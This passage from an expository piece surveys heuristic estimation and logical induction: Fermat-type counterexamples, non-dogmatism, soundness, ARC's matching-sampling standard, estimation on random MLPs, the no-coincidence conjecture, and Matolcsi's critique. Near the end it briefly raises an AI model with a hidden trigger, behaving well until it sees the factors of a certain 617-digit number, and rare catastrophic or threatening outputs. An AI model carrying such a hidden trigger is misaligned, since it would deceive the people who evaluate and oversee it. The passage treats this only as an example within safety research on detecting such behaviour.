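For exponent 3, the expected number of solutions for each a is about 0.26/a, and these numbers add up to infinity, though very slowly. The expected total is about one solution with a up to 100, two up to 10,000 and three up to a million. There are no solutions with a up to a million. This is only mild evidence against the estimate, because there is about a 5 per cent chance of finding none when three are expected. The estimated probability that a solution exists remains 1.

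A formula changes this. If a³ + b³ = c³, then

(a⁹ + 6a⁶b³ + 3a³b⁶ − b⁹)³ + (−a⁹ + 3a⁶b³ + 6a³b⁶ + b⁹)³ = (3abc(a⁶ + a³b³ + b⁶))³.

So any solution produces another, much larger one, and so on. (If a term on the left is negative, moving it to the other side gives a solution in positive numbers.) Every solution therefore belongs to an infinite family, and it was wrong to treat solutions as independent in the estimate. An infinite expected number of solutions no longer makes a solution certain, since even a small chance of one infinite family makes the expected number infinite.

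According to Christiano and colleagues, a much more careful analysis shows that every large solution comes from a smaller one through this formula. Since there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the estimate drops from 1 to 0. Mathematicians knew the formula centuries before anyone proved Fermat's last theorem, but it is far from obvious, and nothing in the first estimate suggested that such a formula might exist.

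The same method does well on a similar equation. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solution in positive whole numbers. The presumption of independence predicts infinitely many solutions, very thinly spread. Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988, and the smallest solution is 95800⁴ + 217519⁴ + 414560⁴ = 422481⁴.

### Why an inductor's price cannot tend to 0

Under the usual rules of probability, a reasoner who assigns probability 1 to a claim can never revise that probability. A heuristic estimator can, because it calculates a new estimate for each set of arguments instead of updating the old one. But many philosophers and statisticians still consider such confidence a mistake. Dennis Lindley coined the name "Cromwell's rule" for the principle that only logical truths and falsehoods should get probability 1 or 0. The name refers to Oliver Cromwell's plea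 to his opponents to consider that they might be mistaken.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove a version of this rule, called non-dogmatism, for logical inductors. The price of a sentence φ tends to 0 only if the axioms disprove φ, and to 1 only if they prove it.

The proof of the first part adapts the earlier trader that bought one share a day while the price halved daily. Suppose the price of φ tends to 0 in any manner, although the axioms do not disprove φ. The trader now buys one share each time the price halves, at 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. After k purchases, it has spent 1 − 1/2ᵏ dollars and owns k shares.

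The trader can never lose more than a dollar. On every day, some world consistent with the theorems proved so far makes φ true, and in that world the k shares are worth k dollars. The price tends to 0, so k grows without limit, and the trader exploits the market.

To keep its orders continuous, the trader can start buying the second share when the price falls below 1/4 and finish by the time it reaches 1/8. The share still costs at most 25 cents, and the trader still completes every purchase if the price tends to 0.

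For the second part, if the axioms do not prove φ, they do not disprove its negation. The price of the negation therefore has a limit above 0. The limiting prices of φ and its negation add up to 1, so the price of φ cannot tend to 1.

This proof doesn't assume that φ is true, so non-dogmatism also applies to false sentences that the axioms cannot disprove. For example, a program could search for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic and halt if it finds one. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the program runs forever, but Gödel showed that the axioms cannot prove this. An inductor over Peano arithmetic must therefore give a positive limiting probability to the false claim that the program halts. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the inductor learns not to expect a contradiction within any specified computable length of time, however long, so the remaining probability is for a contradiction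 later than any such deadline.

Non-dogmatism also constrains only the limit of a logical inductor's probabilities. If the twin prime conjecture is unprovable from the chosen axioms, the inductor may assign it probability 1 for a time, but that probability must converge to a value below 1, whereas the presumption of independence gives exactly 1.

Infinite lists of axioms show the same difference. Standard set theory (ZFC) has infinitely many axioms. If each had an independent probability of 1/2, the first twenty would all hold with probability about one in a million, and all of them together with probability 0. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a program can list the axioms and they are consistent with a logical inductor's own, the inductor's limiting price for "the first n axioms all hold" stays above some fixed positive number for every n. The inductor therefore cannot, in the limit,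 treat these axioms as independent coin flips.

### A reason for every truth

Christiano and colleagues ask whether non-dogmatism is a basic principle of reasoning. It implies that any sentence nobody can disprove has some chance of being true for no reason. Their alternative is soundness, which requires that no arguments can irreversibly drive the estimate of a true sentence towards 0.

Suppose mathematicians found that, beyond some point, p + 2 was composite for every prime p they checked. They would soon stop betting on new twin primes, whatever the density argument implied, but they would also look for a reason why that argument had failed. Soundness requires that such a reason always exists and that the estimator accepts it.

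In symbols, an estimator is sound if every true statement φ satisfies

inf<sub>Π</sub> sup<sub>Π′ ⊇ Π</sub> G(φ | Π′) > 0.

Here "sup" is the highest estimate that one can reach or approach by adding arguments to Π, and "inf" is the lowest value of this number over all choices of Π. There must be a single positive level to which further arguments can restore the estimate for every Π, even one that an opponent chose to make φ look as implausible as possible.

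The presumption of independence makes a positive probability a strong requirement. Even if a computable property holds for every n, the estimate for the universal statement is 0 unless the estimated chances of an exception shrink fast enough. A sound estimator must therefore accept, for every true universal statement, some argument that exceptions are extremely unlikely for large n. Christiano and colleagues doubt that anyone could prove that an interesting estimator does this, because the proof would have to rule out grand coincidences throughout mathematics.

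They also list four ways in which an estimator could be sound without being interesting.

- It never assigns probability 0 without a disproof. This is non-dogmatism, and it makes the estimator sound as long as its proof system proves only truths.
- It sides with the longest argument supplied so far, so a longer reply can always rescue any statement.
- It accepts inductive evidence. For example, it might give a universal statement a 50 per cent chance after 10¹⁰⁰ confirmed cases, and a true statement never runs out of confirmed cases.
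- It always allows for structure that nobody has noticed, even where no such structure exists.

They therefore care about soundness only for deductive estimators that meet the other conditions as well.

A logical inductor meets a counterpart of soundness by being non-dogmatic. It also meets a counterpart of a stricter version, in which the probability of a true sentence φ must recover to more than ε × 2^(−|φ|), where |φ| is the sentence's length in binary and ε is a small constant. The argument for the stricter version assumes that the estimator's probabilities are well calibrated. There are at most 2ᵏ sentences of length k, so if the estimator gave each of them a probability below ε/2ᵏ, the expected number of true ones would be less than ε. With a suitable binary code, the expected number of exceptions across all lengths is still at most ε.

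Garrabrant and colleagues prove a very similar bound for the inductor, but they use the length of the shortest program that prints the sentence instead of the sentence's own length. That program is never much longer than the sentence, so their bound is at least as strong, apart from the constant. But the inductor gives the same minimum to false sentences that nobody can disprove. This minimum comes from the traders, not from any argument about the sentence.

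### Coincidences in mathematics

Soundness is close to an informal principle that the mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed, that a surprising mathematical statement is not true unless it is true for a reason. Gowers (2023) calls this a "no-miracle" principle in *What makes mathematicians believe unproved mathematical statements?*, and argues that when mathematicians call a statement probable, they are judging whether there is likely to be a reason for it.

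The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* illustrates this with the digits of π. Nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion. But if 3 made up 11 per cent of it, mathematicians would expect an explanation, even if they could not find a proof. The paper also proposes a formal version of the principle for circuits.

Chebyshev's bias is a real example of such a surprise. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev observed that primes leave remainder 3 on division by 4 slightly more often than remainder 1, although one might expect a tie. A heuristic explanation came much later. Prime powers should be evenly divided between the two remainders, but the square of an odd prime always leaves remainder 1, so the primes themselves must leave remainder 3 more often to compensate. When the Alignment Research Center wrote about the bias, mathematicians had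 this explanation but could prove the bias only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

Christiano and colleagues believe that mathematicians have found heuristic explanations for most of the patterns they have studied closely, and that a determined search would usually explain the others within months or years. This is their impression, not a count, and nobody has formally defined what counts as an explanation. In *Opinion 90*, Doron Zeilberger writes that most mathematicians take for granted that every coincidence has a reason, and he calls this belief unprovable. The Alignment Research Center reports that some researchers share the intuition and others do not.

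Gowers applies the principle only to sufficiently natural statements. Some restriction is necessary because certain definable numbers have digits that no program can predict better than chance. For each k, exactly one of the 2ᵏ possible statements about the first k binary digits of such a number is true, and there is generally no reason why it is that one. Soundness can still hold for these statements because it requires only a positive probability, and 1/2ᵏ is positive.

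The consistency of ZFC is a harder case. There are infinitely many possible proofs, and if each has some independent chance of reaching a contradiction, one of them almost certainly will. If ZFC is consistent, a sound estimator must accept some argument against this conclusion. Christiano and colleagues suggest two such arguments.

One argument for the consistency of ZFC is that its axioms are not an arbitrary list. Most of them say that new sets can be formed from old ones by a few basic operations, and repeating these seems to build a collection of sets in which all the axioms hold. The other argument relies on an estimator that gives weight to the mere existence of a persuasive argument. ZFC proves that every finite set of its own axioms has a consistency proof within ZFC. Such an estimator would therefore rate every finite set as almost surely consistent, and ZFC as well, since any contradiction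 uses only finitely many axioms. Christiano and colleagues consider it too early to say whether either argument works. A logical inductor over ZFC keeps the probability of consistency above 0 without using these arguments, but it can never become certain that ZFC is consistent.

### Believing every true statement of one form

The logical induction algorithm lacks the property of growing more certain about a true universal statement as one checks more instances. Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed at a July 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that this property has a surprising drawback, and MIRI's *New report* (2014) made the result public.

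A Π₁ statement has the form "every x has a certain property", where a computer can check the property for any given x. Goldbach's conjecture is an example. A Π₂ statement has the form "for every x there is a y that has a certain relation to x", where a computer can check the relation for any given pair. The twin prime conjecture is an example, because it means that for every number there is a larger pair of twin primes. Sawin and Demski proved that if computable probabilities converge to 1 on every true Π₁ statement and satisfy some plausible coherence conditions, they converge to arbitrarily low values on some short, true Π₂ statements.

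To see why, suppose a program assigns a price to every sentence every day, the prices converge to coherent probabilities, and the price of every true Π₁ statement tends to 1. Let S be the self-referential sentence "for every k and every day N, there is a later day on which the price of S is below 1/k". S is a Π₂ statement because anyone can check the price on a given day by running the program.

Suppose S is false. Then for some k and N, the price of S is at least 1/k on every day after N. This bound is a true Π₁ statement, so its own price tends to 1. Since the bound contradicts S, the price of S must tend to 0. But then the price of S would fall below 1/k on some day after N, which contradicts the bound. So S is true, which means its price falls below every positive level infinitely often. Since the price converges, it must converge to 0, meaning that the program assigns a true statement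 probability 0 in the limit.

A logical inductor avoids this by not becoming certain of every true Π₁ statement. Suppose its axioms prove only truths. If its price for S tended to 0, S would be true, so the axioms could not disprove it, and non-dogmatism would keep the price away from 0. So the price tends to some positive number, and S is false. This means that for some k and N, the price of S is at least 1/k on every day after N. Call this true Π₁ statement T. Each new day confirms T, but the inductor never becomes certain of it. T contradicts S, so their limiting probabilities add up to at most 1, and the limiting probability of S is positive.

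In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) examine a stronger requirement, Gaifman's condition. Under this condition, the probability that "every number has property φ" is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that "the first n numbers all have property φ". An estimator that treats a universal statement as an infinite conjunction follows the same idea.

They prove that if coherent probabilities satisfy this condition and give every theorem of Peano arithmetic probability 1, then they give every true arithmetical statement probability 1 and every false one probability 0. For a true Π₁ statement, each finite list of instances is a theorem and has probability 1, so the limit, which is the statement's own probability, is also 1. A false Π₁ statement has a provable exception, so its probability is 0. The same argument extends to Π₂ statements and then to every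 more complex form. But Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can define arithmetical truth, so no program can compute these probabilities or even approach them in the limit.

Without Gaifman's condition, Mercier and colleagues construct coherent probabilities that a program can approach. They consider these probabilities practically useless because no one can tell at any finite stage how close the program has come. The same objection can be raised against a logical inductor's limiting prices.

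Sawin and Demski's theorem applies less directly to heuristic estimators. It does not rule out soundness, which requires only that true statements get positive probability, not certainty. An estimator also has no single sequence of estimates to which the theorem could apply, although one could be created by supplying all possible arguments one at a time in a fixed order. If these estimates always converged to coherent probabilities, and to 1 for every true Π₁ statement, they would converge to 0 for some true Π₂ statement. Even then, the estimator could be sound if supplying the arguments in some other order would raise the estimate again. The theorem does mean that ARC cannot hope for an estimator whose estimates always converge to the truth for both kinds of statement, whatever order the arguments come in.

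### Frequencies in place of the presumption

A logical inductor learns how often similar statements are true, rather than presuming independence. It has no rule that requires it to multiply probabilities.

Garrabrant and colleagues use an example with very late digits of π. The Ackermann function (Ack) grows so fast that Ack(4, 4) is far too large to write out in decimal. Let φₙ be the sentence that the Ack(n, n)-th digit of π is a 7. These sentences are easy to write down, but there is no known practical way to decide them for large n. Ideally, the inductor would assign each one a probability of about 0.10 until it is decided.

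*Logical Induction* calls a sequence of decidable sentences φ₁, φ₂, … pseudorandom with frequency p if the proportion of true sentences tends to p and no efficient rule can select a subsequence with a different proportion. The rule may give sentences weights between 0 and 1 instead of including or excluding each one, and the weights may depend continuously on the market's prices. For such a sequence, the price of φₙ on day n approaches p.

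If the price of φₙ repeatedly rose above 0.12, for example, a trader could sell only on those days. About a tenth of the sentences it sold would be true, because its rule for choosing days is one of the efficient rules the definition covers. It would collect at least 12 cents per share and pay out 10 on average. It could also bound its possible losses by limiting how many unsettled shares it has sold at any time, so it would exploit the market.

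A more general version of the theorem allows the frequency to change over time and covers the earlier sequence, in which late digits of π decide ever larger clusters of sentences. The overall proportion of true sentences in that sequence never settles, so this version applies only to selections that place a limited total weight on any stretch of days before the answers could come in. If the digits are as unpredictable as they seem, about half the sentences in such selections are true, and the inductor's prices approach 0.50.

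Product estimates can arise in the same way. Let ψₙ be the statement that the digit after digit number Ack(n, n) is also a 7. If "φₙ and ψₙ" is true in one case out of a hundred and looks random, its price approaches 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01. If the two digits were always equal, the price would approach 0.10 instead, even if nobody supplied an argument that they are connected. An estimator that presumes independence returns 0.01 from the first pair, before there is any record to learn from, and keeps returning it until somebody finds the connection.

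These theorems cover only sentences that the axioms prove or disprove, so they give no frequency for a universal statement that may be undecidable. Let U be the statement that none of the digits at positions Ack(1, 1), Ack(2, 2), Ack(3, 3) and so on is a 7. An estimator that presumes the digits are independent multiplies 0.9 by itself forever and returns 0. If one of the digits is a 7, the deductive process eventually disproves U, and the inductor's price for U also tends to 0. If none is, the estimator keeps returning 0 until somebody supplies a reason for the absence of 7s, while the inductor's price for U converges to a value above 0 whether or not such a reason exists.

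## Doing at least as well as random sampling

None of the conditions so far limits an estimate's error when nobody has proved any bounds. In 2025 ARC adopted a standard that does. *Competing with sampling* proposes that an estimate deduced from the structure of a circuit or neural network should be at least as accurate as the average of as many random runs as fit in the same computing time. Before this, ARC had no benchmark for judging whether its methods were good enough.

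ARC chose sampling as the baseline partly because it works badly for rare events, such as an AI model doing something catastrophic. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is then 10⁻¹⁸, so it would take about 10¹⁸ samples to see it once. But if we know the conditions are independent, we can estimate each probability separately, using about three million samples in all, and multiply the results.

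### The error to match

The average of n random samples of a quantity with variance v has an expected squared error of v/n. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49 per cent of its inputs. The variance of its output is 0.49 × 0.51, or about 0.25, so the expected squared error is 0.0025 with 100 samples and 0.000025 with 10,000. A quick calculation that treats all the gates as independent might return 0.50, with a squared error of 0.0001. This is more accurate than sampling with fewer than about 2500 samples, and less accurate than sampling with more. To do at least as well as sampling, an estimator with time for more than 2500 samples has to account for whatever makes the average 0.49 instead of 0.50.

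One possible reason is that different gates share inputs. For example, "(x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃)" is true with probability 1/8, but treating the two clauses as independent gives 1/16. The estimator can use an argument about such connections to correct its estimate without running the circuit.

The output might instead depend only on the first ten bits, with the circuit outputting 1 on 502 of their 1024 combinations for no particular reason. Once the estimator has an argument that the other 90 bits don't matter, it should run the circuit on as many of the 1024 combinations as it has time for and count each of the others as 1/2. If the 1024 outputs are like coin flips, the expected squared errors are as follows.

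| Runs | Sampling | Structural estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.00024 |
| 64 | 0.0039 | 0.00023 |
| 512 | 0.00049 | 0.00012 |
| 1024 | 0.00024 | 0 |

With 512 runs, the structural estimate is only four times better. Because of cases like this, ARC asks only that an estimator match sampling in general. It expects an estimator that always matches sampling to do far better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

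### The matching sampling principle

Sampling would meet this standard, so ARC also requires the estimator to be "mechanistic", its newer word for deductive. The word has no formal definition, but the working rule is that an estimator must never assume that the cases it hasn't examined resemble those it has. Mike Winer, a researcher at ARC, gives an example in which each number up to 2³⁰ scores 1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose an estimator examines a thousand of these numbers and their scores add up to −14. A sampling estimator would put the average score at −14/1000. A mechanistic estimator would count every unexamined number as 0 and put the average at −14/2³⁰, which is practically 0. It may pick the thousand numbers at random, as long as it doesn't extrapolate from them.

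The formal statement concerns a program M with parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network. The program takes a context c, which one can think of as a question, and a random input x. The matching sampling principle says that every such M has an estimator G with the following property. For every θ there is some advice π, at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that for every number of samples n:

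- G runs in at most a constant multiple of the time that n runs of M would take.
- On average over random contexts, its squared error is no greater than sampling's: E_c[(G(θ, π, c, n) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ (1/n) · E_c[Var_x(M(c, x))].
- G is mechanistic.

The context prevents the advice from simply stating the answer. If c has 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ answers, far too many to list. The error is averaged over contexts because some may encode programs so intricate that no advice written beforehand could explain them.

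An explanation is of little use if nobody can find it, so ARC has a second version in which an explaining program tracks the network's training and produces the advice along the way, in about the time that training takes. The average is then also over the random choices made in training. ARC rejected X-accuracy because the distribution was arbitrary. Here the training process supplies the distribution, which partly answers that objection.

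The estimator doesn't have to check the advice. For example, a training program might try many random networks and keep the one whose average output is highest purely by luck. The explaining program can detect this but has no short proof of it, so the estimator has to accept the advice without proof. ARC considered requiring advice that the estimator can verify, but would then multiply the estimator's allowed time by the length of θ, which is roughly a million for a network with a million parameters.

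### Products of random functions

ARC has had the most success with random instances, which need no advice because they contain no structure to point out. One such problem is finding the probability that a random vector lies within 90 degrees of each of k random directions. The presumption of independence gives 1/2ᵏ. ARC's algorithm does better by considering the directions one at a time. After each one, it replaces its description of the remaining region with the best low-degree polynomial approximation, since an exact description would grow exponentially. In 100 dimensions, competing with 10,000 samples requires polynomials of degree 2.

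ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* extends this method to other products of random functions. The best components to keep at each step depend on the factors still to come. The algorithm has only their distribution at that point, so it keeps the components that matter most on average. It roughly matches or beats sampling, up to logarithmic factors, both for the random directions and for counting the solutions of random logical formulas with three variables per clause. It is further behind sampling for permanents of random matrices of 0s and 1s.

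If the entries are 1 or −1 instead, an estimator can easily beat sampling by answering 0 for every matrix. The permanent of a 10 × 10 matrix is then a sum of 3,628,800 products, each 1 or −1 and uncorrelated with the others. An estimate of 0 is typically off by about 1900, while an estimate scaled up from the average of 10,000 sampled products is typically off by about 36,000. The significance of matching sampling therefore depends on the problem.

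### Random neural networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies a harder case. (Gabriel Wu wrote the thesis with the Sudoku example.) A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is a simple neural network in which each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights and then applies a fixed function to each result, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. The task is to estimate a particular network's average output over normally distributed inputs, given its randomly chosen weights.

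The algorithm is a form of cumulant propagation, the 2022 method that estimates means, covariances and higher cumulants step by step. The original version isn't accurate enough. In a layer of 256 neurons, two different neurons typically have a covariance of around 1/16, so the terms of a series in powers of the covariance shrink quickly and the series can be cut short. But a neuron's covariance with itself is around 1, so its powers don't shrink. The new algorithm therefore handles cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once separately. Without this and a related correction, the error stops shrinking as the network gets wider.

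Let w be the number of neurons in each layer of the network. Running n samples takes time proportional to n · w². For a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions in place of ReLU, Wu and colleagues prove that their basic algorithm achieves the same accuracy as sampling in the same time, up to constant factors. A more compact version only needs time proportional to n · w, if n is at least about w².

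They tested the algorithms on ReLU networks, using about 17 billion samples per network to establish the true averages. At width 256, with the same number of arithmetic operations, the best versions compared with sampling as follows:

| Hidden layers | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 1000 times better |
| 4 | about 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 | worse, once the algorithm tracks fourth-order cumulants |

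Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows at most like (L/w)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers and K is the highest order of cumulant tracked. Doubling the depth would then multiply this bound by 16 when K is 4. They don't know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling for very deep networks, or for narrow ones at high precision. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* adds that the algorithms are often slower than sampling in actual running time, because nobody has seriously optimized the code.

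In 2026 ARC announced a public contest to improve the algorithms, with at least $100,000 in prizes. *Predicting a network without running*, by the entrant jamesrahenry, describes the contest networks as 32 layers deep and 256 neurons wide, far beyond the depth at which ARC's own methods began to do worse than random sampling.

The results for rare events are more impressive. If an event has probability p, the squared error of sampling n times is about p/n, while the squared error of answering 0 is p². Sampling is therefore worse than answering 0 whenever p is below 1/n. Wu and colleagues tested networks with four hidden layers, the last of which checked whether its inputs exceeded 3. Using as much computation as 5695 samples would take, their algorithm had a relative error of under 30 per cent for probabilities of around one in 570,000.

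All of these networks are untrained. In a trained network, particular high-order cumulants can become important, and the estimator would need advice about which ones to track. ARC has made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer and a trained second layer. But Winer writes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem in which advice points out structure, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". So the published successes test the estimator's default assumptions but barely test its ability to use arguments, which was the original purpose of a heuristic estimator.

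### Whether there is always a reason

The ban on extrapolation makes the principle a strong claim about mathematics. In the earlier sum of a million 0s and 1s, the deductive estimate after a thousand random terms put the proportion of 1s at 0.5002. If the true proportion is 0.70, its squared error is about 0.04, nearly 200 times the 0.21/1000 = 0.00021 expected from sampling. A deductive estimator can match sampling only if the surplus of 1s has a reason and that reason fits in the advice.

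The computational no-coincidence conjecture, which the Alignment Research Center published in 2025, is a precise claim that such reasons exist. It concerns reversible circuits (circuits whose gates can all be run backwards) with 3k input bits and 3k output bits. Call a circuit special if no input ending in k zeros produces an output ending in k zeros. There are 2²ᵏ such inputs, and if the circuit behaves like a random permutation, each has about a 1/2ᵏ chance of producing such an output. For k = 10, there are about a million such inputs, and a random permutation would send about a thousand of them to outputs ending in k zeros. The chance that it sends none there is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

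One special circuit flips every bit, so zeros at the end become ones. The conjecture is that every special circuit has some such structure that can be described briefly. More precisely, the conjecture is that some fast verifier accepts every special circuit when given suitable advice of polynomial length, but for 99 per cent of random circuits, no advice makes it accept.

Replacing 99 per cent with 100 per cent makes the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that every unsatisfiable logical formula has a short proof that it is unsatisfiable. ARC's researchers, like most complexity theorists, think NP ≠ coNP. The weaker version is easier to satisfy because the verifier only has to detect that a circuit isn't typical. It may wrongly accept some circuits that have structure but aren't special.

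There is little evidence for the conjecture. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center report that the small special circuits they generated at random all had obvious structure. They also proved a similar statement about graphs with far too many triangles, but found it too simple to be informative. They acknowledge that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false.

One critic in the discussion argued that most mathematical truths are arbitrary and have no explanation shorter than checking them. ARC replied that the principle doesn't apply to ordinary coincidences. Ten bits can specify 1024 statements, and if each has a 1 per cent chance of being true, about ten will be true for no reason. But a special circuit is so unlikely that we shouldn't expect even one to occur by chance among all the circuits of reasonable size.

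ARC has said that it might change its research direction if the conjecture were refuted. Proving it would still leave much to do, because the conjecture doesn't cover how to find the advice, and its verifier only accepts or rejects, whereas an estimator must return a number.

### Criticism from a former researcher

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left sceptical of its plans. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he argues that some of a network's behaviour has no explanation inside the network. For example, a language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because "Obama" followed "Barack" in its training data. If an explanation can treat this as a brute fact, it is unclear why it couldn't do the same for "the model behaves well when asked to", which would defeat the purpose of explaining the model.

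The opposite mistake is to explain too much. If a model has learned separately that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, a search for better explanations might use its whole budget working out that gravity explains both. Matolcsi saw no way to direct the search to the facts that matter.

Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, replied in the comments on the post that ARC's plans had changed. ARC now expects to explain everything in a purely computational system. For example, an estimator should be able to predict how much losing the queen lowers a chess program's chance of winning, without playing out any games. The advice only needs to describe what training built into the network. The estimator uses its computing time to handle details without a reason, like the 502 combinations in the circuit, so nobody has to decide which ones to explain. For facts about the outside world,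 such as "Obama" coming after "Barack", ARC would look for the simplest set of facts from which the model's performance follows.

This reply makes the plan easier to test, but the test is on trained networks, and ARC has no complete result for those. Jacob Hilton, another ARC researcher, had conceded earlier in the discussion that any realistic application will have to deal with facts learned from data.

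In *Low Probability Estimation*, Matolcsi doubts that anyone could estimate how often a chatbot given ten random words would end a long reply with a particular threat, because it could arrive at the threat in too many unlikely ways. In another example, a model behaves well until it sees the factors of a certain 617-digit number that nobody can yet factor. Even a perfect estimate of its probability of misbehaviour would be too close to 0 to be useful in training.

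In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have explanations, but less than 50 per cent likely that finding the explanations is not much harder than finding the phenomena. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

### One rival or all of them

A logical inductor is also judged against competitors, in its case all efficient traders. These include traders that run a program on some inputs and bet that the other inputs will give similar results. The inductor is allowed to learn from their success, whereas a mechanistic estimator has to do as well as random sampling without extrapolating from samples.

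The estimator only has to do as well as the simplest kind of sampling, and better kinds exist. Importance sampling draws more of the inputs that are likely to produce a rare event and then corrects for this. In Gabriel Wu's experiments on small language models, deductive methods were more accurate than simple sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs, but less accurate than importance sampling. Wilson Wu and colleagues conjecture that a mechanistic method can match any estimation procedure if it is given the history of how the network's parameters were chosen. Matching any procedure would be closer to the inductor's criterion, but the conjecture is far from proved.

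In return, the sampling standard applies at every budget. For any n, an estimator must match the accuracy of n samples in roughly the time it takes to compute them, and one can test this on a finite collection of networks. An inductor's guarantees hold only in the limit, and it may use far more computing time than the methods it is compared with. The theorems about random networks are weaker than the sampling standard because they hold only up to constant factors and for sufficiently wide networks, so the evidence at width 256 comes only from the experiments.

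### What happens to the coherence conditions

The matching sampling principle implies parts of some of ARC's earlier conditions. For example, if a program's output never depends on x, its variance is 0 and a single sample gives the exact answer, so the estimator must also be exact for constant programs.

Linearity follows approximately. The true averages of X and Y add up to the true average of X + Y, so any discrepancy between the estimate for X + Y and the sum of the other two comes from estimation error. If each estimate has a root-mean-square error of 0.01, the root-mean-square discrepancy is at most 0.03. An estimate can also violate a proved bound, but on average by no more than its root-mean-square error.

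| Earlier condition | Under the sampling standard |
|---|---|
| Constants | Implied |
| Linearity | Approximate, on average over contexts |
| Respect for proofs | No longer guaranteed for each estimate |
| Irrelevant, repeated or reordered arguments | Not addressed, since there is one piece of advice |
| Presumption of independence | Kept informally, as part of being mechanistic |
| Iterated estimation and error orthogonality | Left open |

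The last two conditions compare estimates from larger and smaller sets of arguments, and the new estimator receives a single piece of advice. The principle doesn't require a similar condition for computing time, under which an estimator with time for 100 runs would expect no change, on average, from having time for 10,000.

In the second version of the principle, the advice comes from a program designed to help, so cherry-picked arguments are no longer a problem. But an estimator that relies on its advice being helpful has no protection against someone like Bob, who presents only the negative terms of a sum, whereas ARC's original estimator was supposed to handle arguments from anyone.

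## Whether one system can meet both sets of demands

There are at least three ways to combine the two proposals in one system. One could run a logical inductor and give it the supplied proofs as published theorems, or run a heuristic estimator on a growing set of arguments and post its estimates as prices. One could also make the estimator a trader inside an inductor, so that its influence on prices depends on how well its trades do. Nobody has an estimator that meets ARC's conditions, so the last two designs assume one. Even that assumption is slightly too strong, because the exact conditions conflict in a self-referential example.

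### Feeding proofs to an inductor

The logical induction algorithm can run with a deductive process that publishes the conclusions of a given set Π of proofs on day 1 and nothing afterwards. The estimate of a sentence could then be its price on some later day, but it is not obvious which day to use.

The estimate cannot be the limiting price, because no program can compute limiting prices, even when Π is empty. Suppose a program could. Then it could also build a list from new symbols b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on, which the axioms don't mention and which each stand for an arbitrary claim. At step k, it would add "bₖ" or "not bₖ", whichever gives the whole list the lower limiting price. Each step would cut the price at least roughly in half, so the price would tend to 0. But the list would be consistent, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limiting price of any consistent list a program can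 produce stays above some positive number.

Reading prices on a fixed day avoids this problem but loses the guarantees. The system runs a separate market for each set Π and reads it only once. Whether a market meets the criterion doesn't depend on its prices on any single day, so the estimates could take any values without violating the criterion.

A better design keeps one inductor running for all sets and uses conditional prices. Garrabrant and colleagues define the price of φ given ψ as the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ, capped at 1. The cap is needed because an early market might price "φ and ψ" at 0.12 and ψ at 0.01, a ratio of 12. They prove that the conditional prices form a logical inductor for the axioms with ψ added. The same holds if one adds another sentence to the condition every day, as long as a fast program lists the sentences. All the guarantees in the limit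 then apply to the estimates.

### Exact coherence on every day

A small change to the algorithm also makes its prices exactly coherent with the published theorems every day. The original search allows any list of prices between 0 and 1. The modified search allows only lists that are averages of worlds consistent with the theorems published so far. A new rule for adjusting a trial list shifts each price by the number of shares the firm orders, then moves to the nearest allowed list. The allowed lists form a closed convex set, so Brouwer's theorem again provides a list that the rule leaves unchanged.

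At those prices the firm cannot gain in any consistent world. If it gained in some world, moving the list slightly towards that world's truth values would bring it closer to the shifted prices, so it would not have been the nearest list. The rest of the proof carries over, because the criterion only counts consistent worlds.

In this market, a theorem has a price of 1 from the day the deductive process publishes it, and the prices of φ and its negation always add up to 1. Repeating or reordering the sentences in a condition doesn't change the prices. So a system can meet the logical induction criterion while its estimates of truth values are exactly linear and exactly respect the supplied proofs. Its expectations of other quantities still have a rounding error of up to 1/n on day n.

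The drawback of such a market is its running time. If it could find its prices quickly, P would equal NP. One could take a logical formula that has a solution, such as a huge Sudoku puzzle written with "and", "or" and "not", fix each variable in turn at a value that leaves a positive price, and end up with a solution. ARC wants an efficient estimator, but Neyman's linear-programming estimator is efficient only because it may return impossible probabilities such as −1/4, and market prices cannot be negative.

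A logical inductor meets the remaining conditions less well. An irrelevant proof can change how much money various traders have left, and so move an unrelated price. The price of "A and B" may be far from the product of the separate prices until traders have learned from similar cases. The theorems about later prices apply to two sets of proofs only if one set belongs to an earlier day of the same market and the other to a later day. An argument that falls short of a proof can enter the market only as a theorem about a calculation, such as "this density argument gives 0.98", and that theorem affects other prices only if some trader bets on the connection.

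### Posting estimates as prices

Let Πₙ be a growing set that eventually includes every argument, and let the price of φ on day n be G(φ | Πₙ). Linearity and respect for proofs protect this market from a trader who buys both a sentence and its negation, provided the relevant arguments arrive in time, but protecting it from other traders is harder.

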